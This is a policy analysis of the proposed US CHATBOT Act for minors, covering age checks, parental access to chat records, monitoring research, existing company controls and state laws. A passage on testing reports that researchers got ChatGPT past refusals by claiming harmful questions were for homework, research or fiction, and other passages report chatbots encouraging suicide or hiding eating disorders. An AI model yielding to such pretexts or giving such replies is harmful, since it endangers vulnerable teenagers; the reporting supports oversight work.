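CCIA exaggerates when it calls breaches of age verification systems among the "most devastating" of recent years, since other breaches have affected many millions of people. But a stolen ID photo is harder to replace than a password, and 70,000 is a lot of people to put at risk to find out who is under 18.

Discord had collected the documents from people appealing decisions about their age. Under the CHATBOT Act, adults misclassified as teens would go through the same kind of appeal, so even a company that never asked most users for ID could end up holding thousands of documents.

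The bill's limits on using and keeping compliance data would reduce this danger, especially because they also apply to outside contractors. A passport photo can't be stolen from a contractor that has already deleted it. According to OpenAI's help page, Persona deletes selfies and IDs within seven days, and OpenAI never receives them.

But the bill sets no deadline for deleting age-check data, and its limits do not include security standards. They also cover only data that a company collects to comply with the Act. OpenAI introduced age prediction before Cruz introduced the bill, so it could argue that it collects the data for its own safety policy instead. Congress could apply the limits to all age-check data and require companies to delete it within a fixed number of days.

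### How likely are new checks?

The Act would probably never lead OpenAI to ask most adult ChatGPT users for ID. The company already estimates users' ages, and it has little reason to annoy hundreds of millions of customers with a check that the bill does not require. But the Act could make those estimates more intrusive by giving OpenAI a legal reason to search people's conversations for more signs that they are young.

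The change would be greater at companies that now accept whatever birth date a user types. Larger ones would probably add age prediction and an appeal process, since they store enough conversations for the FTC to argue that they should have recognized a child. A start-up might pay a contractor to scan users' faces because it has too little data to predict ages well, or it might do nothing and hope that regulators pursue bigger companies first.

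Congress could make general ID checks less likely by protecting companies that rely in good faith on an age signal from a phone or app store. The protection would need an exception for clear evidence that the signal was wrong. Otherwise, a company could treat a child using her mother's phone as an adult even after she wrote that she was ten.

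## Would parents' access to chats protect children?

A family account would let a parent read all of a child's or teen's conversations with a chatbot. Some parents would find dangers that nobody else had noticed. But no published experiment appears to have tested whether reading these conversations makes children safer, and research on other kinds of monitoring suggests that it can backfire with teenagers.

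### How access is meant to help

A parent who reads the chats might spot a warning sign, such as a plan for self-harm, and step in. A child who knows a parent could look might also behave differently. For example, a 12-year-old may never start a sexual role-play if his mother can read his messages.

The lawsuits show why giving parents access to chats is appealing. Megan Garcia did not know what kind of app her son was using, and according to the Raines' complaint, Adam discussed suicide with ChatGPT in the months before he died. Parents who had read those messages could have acted. But Adam was 16, so under the Act his parents would have had access only if they had chosen a family account.

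Many parents know too little about their children's chatbot use to ask the right questions. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of parents did not know that their teen had used generative AI. A record of the chats would help these parents because it does not depend on what the child chooses to mention.

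### What parents notice in the chats

Parents may still miss what matters most. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) compared 1,489 posts from teenagers' forums on Reddit with 139 from parenting forums, all about young people's use of AI companions. They used a language model to sort the posts by subject, after checking its work against that of human coders.

| What the post discussed | Teen forums | Parenting forums |
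|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

The researchers attribute the gap to what parents can notice. A sexual message stands out in a chat log, and a child who talks to a chatbot until 3 a.m. is tired the next day. But when a girl vents to a chatbot about a fight with a friend, the log looks like any other conversation. Even if she has stopped confiding in anyone else, her mother could read the whole log and find nothing alarming.

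Some parents found serious problems by reading the logs. One learned that a chatbot had encouraged her daughter toward suicide. In another case, a chatbot gave a child ways to hide an eating disorder.

The comparison is limited because the teens and parents came from different families. Parents may also be more likely to post after finding something shocking, so the 47% figure does not measure how often parents who read chats find sexual content.

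Berkane and colleagues advise parents to talk with their children about chatbots rather than rely on monitoring. The advice is sensible, but the study did not test whether talking works better. Few parents seem to have these conversations. In a survey the researchers cite, only about a fifth of parents had discussed appropriate AI use with their child in the previous six months.

The Act's analysis tools could help parents notice harms they tend to miss. According to research cited by Berkane and colleagues, parents treat a single event, such as a mention of suicide, as high risk, while child development experts look for patterns over time. A good tool might show a father that his son now writes to a companion app every night, mostly about being lonely, but a simple search box might also satisfy the bill.

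### What research on monitoring has found

The research on parental monitoring is much older than chatbots. Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, studied 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents. Teens whose parents knew more about their lives got into less trouble, but the parents had learned most of it from what their children chose to tell them, and much less from tracking and surveillance.

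Reading a teen's chats could therefore leave a parent knowing less, if the teen responds by telling the parent less. Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues (2013) followed Dutch families over several years and found that when teens felt their parents were invading their privacy, the teens became more secretive and their parents later knew less about them.

Parental control apps are a closer comparison. In *A Matter of Control or Safety?* (2018), Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 215 pairs of parents and teens. Parents who gave their teens little independence were the most likely to use monitoring apps, and monitored teens had encountered more risks online than unmonitored teens. A parent may install an app after a child has been bullied, so this does not show that the apps failed. Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone reviewed the research on parental controls in 2024 and found that the controls sometimes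 helped, sometimes did harm and sometimes had no effect.

Children tend to dislike the apps. For *Safety vs. Surveillance* (2018), Ghosh and colleagues analyzed 736 reviews of 37 such apps by children and teens. The young reviewers gave the lowest rating in 76% of the reviews, and many complained that the apps invaded their privacy and hurt their relationships with their parents. Angry users are more likely to write reviews, so the reviews are not a fair sample of children's opinions.

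Chatbot records may be more sensitive than anything in these studies, because a teenager may tell a chatbot things she has told nobody else. Reading them is closer to reading her diary than her texts to friends. But unlike a diary, a chatbot replies and may give dangerous advice.

### Would teens stop asking for help?

Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 California high school students to hear different recordings of a doctor's visit. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 67% of the students were willing to seek care from that doctor in the future, compared with 53% when the doctor did not mention it. The visit was imaginary and involved a doctor rather than a chatbot, but the experiment is good evidence that privacy affects whether teenagers ask for help.

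Schools provide a more recent example. In a 2021 survey by CDT, the digital rights group, 80% of students who knew that their school monitored them online said they were more careful about what they searched for, and 58% said monitoring was a reason they didn't share their true thoughts. More careful students might avoid searching for the symptoms of depression as well as for pornography.

If monitoring stops a teenager from confiding in a chatbot, whether that harms him depends on what the chatbot would have said and who else he would talk to. One teenager in Berkane's study wrote that a chatbot had told them their life was worth living, while another described an AI "therapist" that told a user they had no worth. A teenager who talks to an aunt instead may be better off, but if he tells nobody, the chats his parents can now read won't contain the warning they were looking for.

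He could also move the conversation to another app. Driscoll and colleagues note that children regularly get around restrictions on phones and websites. A boy with a family account on ChatGPT could lie about his age to open an adult account on a companion app with weaker safeguards. His parents would still see a reassuring record of homework questions on ChatGPT.

### Secret and open monitoring

The Act does not expressly require anyone to tell a minor that a parent can read the chats. Secret access would give a parent a franker record at first, because a teen who did not know about it would have no reason to hold back. But he would also have no reason to avoid risky behavior on account of the supervision. If the parent brought up what she had read, she would reveal how she knew it, and the teen might never trust her with a secret again.

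Open monitoring will make some teens hold back from the start, but they can decide what to write and object if they think the rule is unfair. Britain's data protection regulator has a code for online services likely to attract children, under which a service that lets a parent monitor a child must give the child an obvious sign while the monitoring is happening. Congress could add a similar rule to the CHATBOT Act in one sentence.

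The notice would matter most when a parent creates a family account after the child has already been using an ordinary one. Suppose a 16-year-old has used an ordinary account for a year, believing that nobody at home could read her chats. If her father then creates a family account, section 5 gives him access to "a full record", and the bill does not specify whether that record starts on the day he signs up. On a plain reading, he could see the whole year. A fairer rule would give him access only to conversations after she received notice.

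### Children with hostile or abusive parents

Parents who can read a child's chats may not use them to help the child. In US child protection statistics, about three-quarters of the people found to have abused or neglected a child are the child's parents. If a boy tells a chatbot that his father beats him, his father could read exactly what he said.

Access to chats can also harm children whose parents are not violent. ITIF warns that records are risky for children whose parents "do not have their best interests in mind". It points out that young people use chatbots to discuss subjects they feel unsafe raising at home, including LGBTQ+ identity and health. Berkane's study includes a teenager who began to question their sexual orientation while using a chatbot, and another who realized that what they had considered bullying was sexual assault. If parents discovered such chats, some would respond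 kindly, but others would throw the child out.

The access rule in the U.S. Senate's April text has no exception for any of these cases. It also does not settle which parent controls the account after a divorce. In a custody fight, one parent might search months of the child's chats for complaints about the other.

An exception would be hard to design well. The company's software or staff would have to look for signs of abuse in private messages. Refusing access might also alert an abusive father that his son had mentioned the abuse. Letting any minor mark a conversation about abuse or health as private would be less conspicuous, but a child could then use the same setting to hide other dangers.

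Teachers, nurses and therapists must report suspected abuse to the authorities, and the think tank ITIF wants similar duties for AI companions that play similar roles. Disclosures of abuse would then go to someone other than the abuser. However, if software wrongly flagged a short story as a disclosure, the authorities could investigate an innocent family.

### Is the record a security risk?

EFF objects that the Act would make companies create a "permanent, centralized record" of teens' conversations. EFF warned the Senate committee that hackers, identity thieves and people involved in lawsuits would want access to the record.

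The bill requires access to a "full record" but does not set a retention period, so it neither makes the record permanent nor specifies when companies may delete it. Each company would keep its own records, only for family accounts, with no national database.

Companies already store much of this material. The substitute text of Senator Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), includes a finding that chatbots "often retain user inputs and personal data" to personalize replies and train models. OpenAI normally keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then removes it from its systems within 30 days.

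EFF's warning about lawsuits is sound, but the risk exists without the Act. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted. The order stopped applying to new conversations that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

The Act would still add some new risks. A teenager can now protect herself by deleting a chat. In a family account, that would leave the parent without a full record, so companies would probably keep a copy. According to CADE, CDT told the committee that for children under 13, providers might have to "retain records of children's most private conversations". Keeping records would be a bigger change for a small service that now stores nothing than for OpenAI.

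Parental access also gives attackers another way to read children's chats. Someone who guessed a mother's password could read her son's chats without breaking into the company's systems. In January 2026, security researchers found that Bondu, which sells an AI toy, had exposed more than 50,000 transcripts of children's conversations to anyone with a Google account, through a website partly meant for parents. Bondu quickly fixed the problem.

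The bill's limit on keeping compliance data may not help, because it covers only data that a company "voluntarily collects". A company could argue that it collects conversations to run the chatbot, or that a record the law requires is not voluntary.

Congress could borrow rules from other bills. The People-First Chatbot Act, in a text published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026), would forbid companies from selling chat logs and generally require them to delete the logs within five years, which is still a long time to keep a child's secrets. The SAFE KIDS Act, in a text from Senator John Curtis (2026), has a clause stating that companies need not weaken their encryption to reach a user's content. A similar clause in the CHATBOT Act would make clear that a company could store the record in a form that only the family could unlock. A hacker who stole the company's copy would then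 be unable to read it, though someone with a parent's stolen password still could.

### How a full record fits with a short memory

If a parent chose a short memory for the chatbot, the company would still keep messages in the parent's copy after deleting them from the chatbot's memory.

The arrangement makes sense for stopping the chatbot from drifting or exploiting remembered information. But a mother might choose a one-day memory because she wants her daughter's confessions deleted, and a record of them would remain. Section 5 requires a clear explanation of what each setting covers, so the company should have to tell her this.

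It would also need a separate tool for parents. If a father asked the chatbot what his son had discussed last month, the chatbot could not answer because it would no longer have the messages.

Casper reported that Markey defended the 30-day limit in his own bill by warning that chatbots could have "a permanent memory for minors". Giving parents a record with no end date raises a similar concern, since they could bring up something their 17-year-old had typed at age nine.

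Congress could make the record expire after, say, 90 days. A parent who checks every month would lose little, but slow changes over a year would be harder to notice, and a family could lose the kind of evidence that the Raines' complaint relies on.

### Alerts, summaries and access that shrinks with age

Many parents do not want to read every chat. Driscoll and colleagues showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 short, simulated chatbot exchanges, such as a child asking whether he could climb onto the roof to see the stars. They asked how the parents would like to find out about such conversations, and parents could choose more than one option. Twenty wanted alerts about worrying messages, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries. Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often.

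The sample was small, and the researchers did not interview any children. Seeing a series of worrying examples may also have made the parents more eager for alerts. Even so, the results suggest that the Act's full record is more than some parents need. Sixteen of the parents also wanted the chatbot to direct a child to a parent, a counselor or another source of help, which would not require anyone to read the chat.

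Every narrower design gives something up:

| Design | What the parent would see | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Main subjects and changes over time | The exact words, and errors the software makes |
| Alerts for acute danger | A notice about a specific threat | Slower harms, such as dependence |
| Access that shrinks with age | Everything for a young child, less for a teen | Oversight of the oldest minors |
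| Temporary access after an alert | Messages near the incident, for a limited time | Older context that might explain it |

In August, the committee added a requirement to notify parents with family accounts if a minor is suicidal, but Cruz did not present these alerts as a replacement for the full record.

Many alerts would be false, because acute danger is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of all ChatGPT users write about planning suicide in a given week. At that rate, 1,500 of a million teenage users would do so. If software caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would send 1,350 correct alerts and nearly 10,000 false ones. Trained reviewers could remove many of the false alerts, but strangers would then read teenagers' private messages before their parents did.

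An alert still protects privacy better than a transcript, and doctors already follow a similar principle. The American Academy of Pediatrics supports confidential care for adolescents, with exceptions when someone is in serious danger. Hearing about such exceptions may deter some adolescents from seeking care. In Ford's experiment, 72% of students were willing to return to a doctor who promised complete confidentiality, but only 62% if the doctor explained its limits. That was still more than the 53% who would return when the doctor promised nothing.

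The American Psychological Association's 2023 advice on social media supports adjusting parents' access by age. It recommends that adults monitor most children aged about 10 to 14 by reviewing what they see, discussing it and coaching them. It says young people should then gain independence gradually as they mature and develop the necessary skills, and that adults should balance monitoring with young people's need for privacy. The advice was written before most teenagers used chatbots, but it applies reasonably well to chatbots too. The Act, by contrast, gives the parent of a 17-year-old with a family account the same access as the parent of an eight-year-old.

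However, age doesn't reliably predict which children are in danger. A rule that ended parents' access at 15 would have given the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, no information about his chats unless it also included alerts.

Driscoll and colleagues propose privacy by default. A parent would need a stated reason to see more, the access would end after a set time, and the child would know about any change. Congress could adapt this for teens by letting parents choose a family account with alerts and adjustable settings but no routine access to the chats. An alert would give the parent a week's access to the messages around it. Parents of children under 13 could keep access to the full record, since younger children need less privacy and are less able to recognize a harmful conversation on their own.

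## How the Act compares with the controls companies already offer

Opponents of the CHATBOT Act argue that parents already have the tools it would require. The day before the committee vote, CCIA urged parents to guide their children's habits with "the many tools available" in *Senate Commerce Committee to Markup Several Bills Aimed at Online Safety* (2026). ITIF wrote that the rules on family accounts would "legislate what most platforms already have in place". But in the same paper, ITIF supports legislation to give parents easy-to-use controls, including one for chatbot flattery.

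The sponsors' claim that parents lack tools is strongest where existing controls are voluntary, differ between companies, or stay off until a parent finds them and turns them on. As of December 2026, this is true of much of the market, but not of Google's service for young children.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI offers many controls, and some take effect without a parent setting them up. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically puts users it identifies as teens into its teen version.

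The rest depend on a parent and a teen linking their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either of them can initiate the link or end it. A teen can link to only one parent at a time, so if the parents are divorced, only one of them can receive alerts.

A linked parent can turn off saved memories, voice conversations, image generation and the use of the teen's chats to train OpenAI's models, all of which are normally on until the parent changes them. Parents can also set "quiet hours" when ChatGPT is unavailable, but these are off by default. The help page lists no daily time limit and no settings for payments, push notifications or rewards. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) describes a reminder to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, but the reminder doesn't block further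 use.

### Gemini

For children under 13, Gemini is off until a parent turns it on in Family Link, Google's app for supervising a child's account. Google emails the parent when the child first uses Gemini and adds filters meant to stop it from claiming to be a person or to have feelings.

After that, the parent has little detailed control. Oberoi (2026), in *Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats on a timer*, called the choice "all or nothing". Oberoi found unreleased code for a daily limit that would lock the child out of Gemini until the next day, but companies sometimes drop such features before release. For now, parents can use Family Link's screen time limits. These apply to Android and ChromeOS devices, according to Google's *Family Link Disclosure for Parents of Children under 13*, so they would not stop a child from opening Gemini on a Windows laptop.

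On December 1, Google announced an assistant that lets parents change Family Link settings by asking for what they want (Brooks, 2026, *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier*). ChatGPT has a similar feature. These assistants could help parents who give up on settings menus.

### Meta AI

Meta AI is the assistant inside Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. Meta applies some protections to all its Teen Accounts and, according to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), to suspected teens who claim to be adults. Minors can no longer chat with the characters that Meta's users create.

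A parent who sets up supervision can limit a teen's time on Instagram, Facebook or Messenger and schedule breaks. These limits cover the whole app, so a parent cannot limit time with Meta AI without also limiting time spent messaging friends there. When Meta announced its AI controls in October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that parents would not be able to turn off Meta AI.

### Character.AI, Claude and Copilot

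Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors took effect on November 25, 2025. Before that, the company limited minors to two hours of chat a day and then lowered the limit further, according to Fortune (2025). Teens can still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. The app also has a weekly report for parents, but the teen decides whether to share it (THE Journal, *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns*, 2025).

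Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude. For Microsoft's Copilot, parents can fall back on the company's Family Safety app, which sets time limits on Windows devices and blocks websites.

### How the controls compare

The table compares the Act's family account with the controls on three services that allow minors. The Act's column is based on the April text, except for suicide alerts, which the committee added in August.

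| Feature | The Act | ChatGPT | Gemini for under-13s | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Family account for children; a parent's consent for teens | Ages 13 and up; linking to a parent is optional | A parent must turn it on | Ages 13 and up; supervision is optional |
| Time limits | Set by the parent | Quiet hours only | No limit for Gemini itself; device limits available | Limits on the whole app |
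| Memory | Parent limits it by time or number of inputs | Parent can turn saved memories off | No parental setting listed | No parental setting listed |
| Parent's view of chats | Full record | None | None | Up to ten topics from the past week |
| Suicide or self-harm alerts | Required for family accounts | Yes, if linked | None as of early November | Yes, if supervised |
| If the parent does nothing | No account | Teen protections on; memory on; no quiet hours | No access | Teen protections on; no topics or alerts for the parent |

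ITIF's claim is therefore about half right. Parents can already get some form of time limit, and two of the three services send alerts. But none lets parents limit the chatbot's memory to a set number of days or messages, and only Google's service for young children requires a parent to act before it starts.

The companies restrict some chatbot behavior that the April text has no rule on. Meta's policy bars its assistant from discussing romance or sex with teens, and OpenAI has tried to stop ChatGPT from expressing personal feelings toward them.

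### No transcripts for parents

None of these services shows parents a full transcript. Even when OpenAI warns a parent about self-harm, it gives only a brief description of the concern, and its support staff cannot supply the conversation. Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, wrote that Gemini had no way to report a child's messages to parents. Character.AI's weekly report also leaves out the chats.

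Meta comes closest, but its topics are very broad. In an example from Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask Meta AI*, a question about how to comfort a friend whose siblings ignore him appears as "Relationships". "Health and Well-being" covers physical health, emotional health and substance use. Meta lists every subtopic whenever any one of them comes up, so a parent can't tell whether their teen asked about a sprained ankle or about pills. The teen can see the same list, so the monitoring isn't secret.

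Parents can ask to look at a child's phone, but the child may have deleted the chats first. Giving parents the full record of chats is therefore the biggest change the Act would make, and it would reverse a deliberate choice by several companies.

Google would have to change the most to let parents read their children's conversations. It does not let children under 13 use Keep Activity, the setting that lets older users save their Gemini history. A family account would require Google to save these children's conversations.

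### AI agents

The newest products can carry out tasks as well as chat. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, for example, can browse public websites and run code that connects to online services. Teens can use it, and both abilities are on by default in a linked account. A parent can turn off each one, but turning off network access for code does not affect web searches, plugins or the built-in browser.

The Act's list of controls predates most teenagers' use of AI tools that can shop, browse or connect to other services. It would let a parent stop unprompted messages and block payments, and blocking payments matters more when software can shop. But the list does not mention browsing or connections to other services. The phrase "privacy and account settings" might cover them in a family account, but the settings that the Act locks in an ordinary teen account would not include them.

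OpenAI's alerts are also limited, since warnings about disordered eating apply only to ordinary chats. If a girl asked ChatGPT Work to plan a week of starvation meals, her father would not receive that warning.

### Do the alerts arrive?

Two groups tested ChatGPT's alerts in the fall of 2026, and both found that they often failed.

Common Sense Media tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. Some protections worked. For example, the chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play. But it still talked to teens like a friend, according to *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026).

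Testers received alerts on some older accounts but none on new ones. The figure in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) may sound worse than it is, because a parent needs only one warning about a bad night, not one for each message. The results for new accounts are more worrying, because a mother who links accounts when she has just become frightened for her son would be using that kind of account. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process.

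The Center for Countering Digital Harm (formerly the Center for Countering Digital Hate), which ran the earlier test with accounts for 13-year-olds, also ran a smaller, simpler experiment, which Brinsa describes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. In October, researchers linked four accounts for 13-year-olds to parent accounts, one pair each in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. They waited at least a day, then asked each teen account the same 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs.

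The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide. The American and Canadian parents received no warning, though the researchers kept checking for at least five days. None of the four parents received a warning about eating disorders.

Four accounts are too few to show how often alerts fail, or whether the country made any difference. Each question also started a new conversation, so a reviewer may have seen less of a pattern than a real teenager's chats would show. But the questions were the same in all four countries, and a parent would reasonably expect the same result. According to Brinsa, OpenAI is looking into the results but objects that researchers do not apply the same test to every AI product.

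The failed alerts are the best argument for the Act's full record, because a parent who never received an alert could still check the record. But most parents will not check it without a reason, which an alert is supposed to provide.

A law could also make companies take the alerts more seriously. If the August duty to notify parents became law, the FTC could investigate a company whose warnings did not arrive. States are already trying to do this under older laws. Oregon, for example, sued OpenAI in November for allegedly misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

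### How easily teens get around the controls

The October test also measured whether ChatGPT kept refusing when pressed. The researchers judged 49 of its 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. They then pressed it on the other 71 questions for up to 20 more minutes, often simply by saying the question was for homework, research or fiction. This produced harmful answers to another 49, for a total of 98, or 82%. The testers were determined adults asking hard questions, so neither figure shows how often an ordinary teenager would get a harmful answer.

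A parent's settings are even easier to escape. A teen can unlink the accounts, which ends the parent's control and stops the alerts. OpenAI tells the parent when this happens, but the parent can't prevent it. Some settings also apply only to new conversations, so a teen could continue an old one under the previous settings.

The Act would close part of this gap. A parent would manage the family account, so a teen presumably could not leave it on their own and keep chatting. But ITIF points out that children evade time limits by opening more accounts or borrowing someone else's, and the Act would do little to prevent either.

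### How many parents turn controls on

No chatbot company appears to have published the share of teenagers whose parents use its controls. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) reported that the number of US teens under supervision had more than doubled in a year, but it did not give the number, which may still be small.

Older figures from social media suggest that few families used parental controls. In January 2024, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. The same month, The Washington Post reported that fewer than 10% of teens on Instagram had parental supervision at the end of 2022, and that few of the supervising parents had changed any settings.

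Chatbots may do better, since parents have read about the lawsuits. But the social media rates are the best available guide. Suppose a chatbot has a million teenage users, and its software mistakes 12% of them for adults, the rate reported for OpenAI's age prediction:

| How the control works | Teens it reaches |
|---|---|
| Parent must turn it on, at Snapchat's 2% | 20,000 |
| Parent must turn it on, at 10% | 100,000 |
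| On by default for every teen the company identifies | 880,000 |

Even with a poor age check, a setting that is on by default reaches almost nine times as many teenagers as an opt-in setting would at the higher opt-in rate. ChatGPT's quiet hours are off by default, so they probably protect few people's sleep.

The figure for the default depends on every parent consenting. Under the Act, a teen whose parent never answered the consent request would have no account, so some of the 880,000 would lose access to the chatbot instead of getting a safer one.

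The comparison also weakens the case for part of the Act. The family account is optional for teens, so the full record, the parent's alerts and the memory limit would reach only families who chose it. More parents would probably choose it than use Snapchat's parental controls, because the company would have to offer it when asking for consent. But if only 10% did, the parents of nine in ten identified teens would still get neither the record nor the alerts. Most of the Act's effect on teens would then come from the locked defaults in ordinary teen accounts.

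### What the Act would change for each service

For ChatGPT, the Act would replace optional account linking with required parental consent and turn on several protections by default. OpenAI would have to build an actual time limit, a finer memory control and a record for parents. The work would be considerable, but similar to what OpenAI has already done in building linked accounts, training reviewers and making a teen version.

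Google has already done the hardest part of complying for children under 13, because Family Link connects a child's account to a parent. It would still need to add the individual settings and the record. Google would have more to do for teenagers, because the Act would require consent for each new teen account.

Under the April text, Meta could avoid much of the Act because its assistant is built into apps that have another primary function. If the August version dropped the primary function test, Meta would have to show full conversations, instead of its current list of topics, to parents who chose family accounts.

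The Act would make the most difference at small companion apps that accept any birth date and offer no parental controls. The companies behind them are also the least likely to have the staff to build those controls, and the FTC may not notice these companies for years.

### Would companies bar minors instead?

Anthropic and Character.AI already bar minors from chatting with their AI. The Act would give other companies another reason to do so, because a company would have to build the same controls no matter how few teenagers it served.

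OpenAI is unlikely to give up its teenage users, because it has just launched a product for them and they will be paying adults in a few years. Google has similar reasons to keep teenagers, but it might decide that Gemini for under-13s is not worth the extra duties. That would be odd, because Google's service for young children is the one that already puts a parent in charge.

Smaller companies would have the opposite incentive. A companion app with 5,000 teenage users could add a line to its terms requiring users to be 18, at almost no cost. The Act would still apply if the company knew that some users were younger, but a ban that exists only in the terms might again lead children to lie about their age, as COPPA did.

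A ban also doesn't delete old conversations. Character.AI is now selling its app and its users' chats in bankruptcy. State attorneys general, 42 of whom moved to block the sale, say that 2.1 million of its more than 21 million American accounts belong to minors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Brinsa reports that the opening bidder's $10 million offer depends on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without new consent from users.

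The Act's termination rule would have helped here, because a company that closed a minor's account under the rule would have to delete the minor's personal data. A company that only stops minors from chatting has no such duty under its own policy, and a new owner may not keep the company's promises to parents.

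## State chatbot laws and what the Act would do to them

States have moved faster than Congress. Twelve states had passed some kind of safety law for consumer chatbots by July 2026, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, and several of the newest take effect on January 1, 2027. The CHATBOT Act as introduced would leave most of these laws in place, but the clause protecting stricter state rules mentions only children under 13.

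The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, so many more laws may follow. Most bills never become law, though. Alabama's HB 324, for example, failed, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*.

### Five state laws

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which give humanlike replies and can meet a user's social needs over a continuing relationship. Companies must disclose that the chatbot is AI, detect signs of suicidal thoughts, direct users to help, and filter sexually explicit content for minors (PYMNTS, *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors*, 2026). By default, they must also remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. The law gives parents no controls. People harmed by a violation can sue for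 at least $1,000 per violation.

Washington's HB 2225 similarly requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bars them from producing sexually explicit or otherwise harmful content for minors. Consumers can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

Colorado's HB 1263 applies to "conversational AI services", which are not limited to chatbots that act as friends. Companies must tell minors they are talking to AI, avoid using points or similar rewards to keep them engaged, and take reasonable steps against sexual content. The law also gives families tools to manage a minor's privacy and account settings, so it is closer to the CHATBOT Act than the first two laws. But it does not require a parent to approve a teen's account.

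California's second law, SB 1119, is much more demanding. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine and sets time limits for minors. Companies must have a safety plan and alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that the law also bars emotionally manipulative behavior and requires safety assessments, testing, independent audits and better parental controls.

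New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, bars companies from offering minors 12 categories of features, including pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and having lewd conversations. Companies must use several methods to establish users' ages, including at least one that doesn't require a government ID, and must delete the age data afterward.

| Law | Services covered | What parents get | Enforcement | Start date |
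|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | No controls | Injured people can sue | January 1, 2026 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Companion chatbots | No controls | The state and consumers can sue | January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado HB 1263 | Conversational AI services | Privacy and account tools | The state, under its consumer protection law | January 1, 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Companion chatbots | Controls and self-harm alerts | Companies can be liable for failing to act | Normally January 1, 2027 |
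| New York S9051B | Companion chatbots | The law mainly bans features instead | Penalties of up to $25,000 per violation | January 1, 2027 |

The date given for SB 1119 is when a California law signed in September usually takes effect, but some of the bill's duties could start later.

New York's prohibitions may be hard to apply. Gluck told LaCasse that the categories are broad and that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a 14-year-old writes that she failed a test and the chatbot replies that it is sorry to hear that, a strict reader might say the chatbot is pretending to be human. A company could avoid the risk by making its chatbot colder, but that might not help a girl who needs encouragement.

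### How the state laws compare with the Act

The states go further than the Act on what a chatbot may say and do. New York bans chatbots that pose as a minor's boyfriend or girlfriend, while the April text of the CHATBOT Act has no rule on romance. California's SB 1119 makes companies test their products and pay for independent audits. The Act would make companies offer a time limit and a memory setting but would not require them to check whether either makes children safer.

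Some states also give families stronger rights. In California, for example, a parent can already sue under SB 243, whereas the Act would leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general.

The Act goes further on parental control, since none of the five laws appears to require a parent's consent for every teen account or give parents a full record of the conversations. The Act's maximum penalty per violation is also more than twice New York's. But the Act's biggest advantage is that it would give basic protections to residents of the 38 states that, by LaCasse's count, had no consumer chatbot safety law in July.

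A company could usually obey both the Act and state law. If California's time limit were shorter than the one in a teen's account, the company could apply California's. A parent with a family account might want to raise the limit, but section 5 only gives parents the ability to "limit" time, not to extend it past what a state allows.

New York's age checks would also make the Act easier to enforce there, just as the GUARD Act's checks would nationwide.

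Even if the president signed the CHATBOT Act before this Congress ends, companies would have a year to prepare. By the time the Act applied to them, the state laws that start in January would have been in force for almost a year, and Congress could learn from how they had worked.

### How companies have shaped the laws

Companies have tried to influence these laws as well as oppose them. McQue reported for NPR in September 2026 that Google was helping to write state chatbot safety laws while seeking exemptions for some of its products. A company that builds chatbots can give legislators useful advice about which safeguards are feasible. The exemptions deserve more suspicion, because none of a law's duties apply to a product that falls outside its definition.

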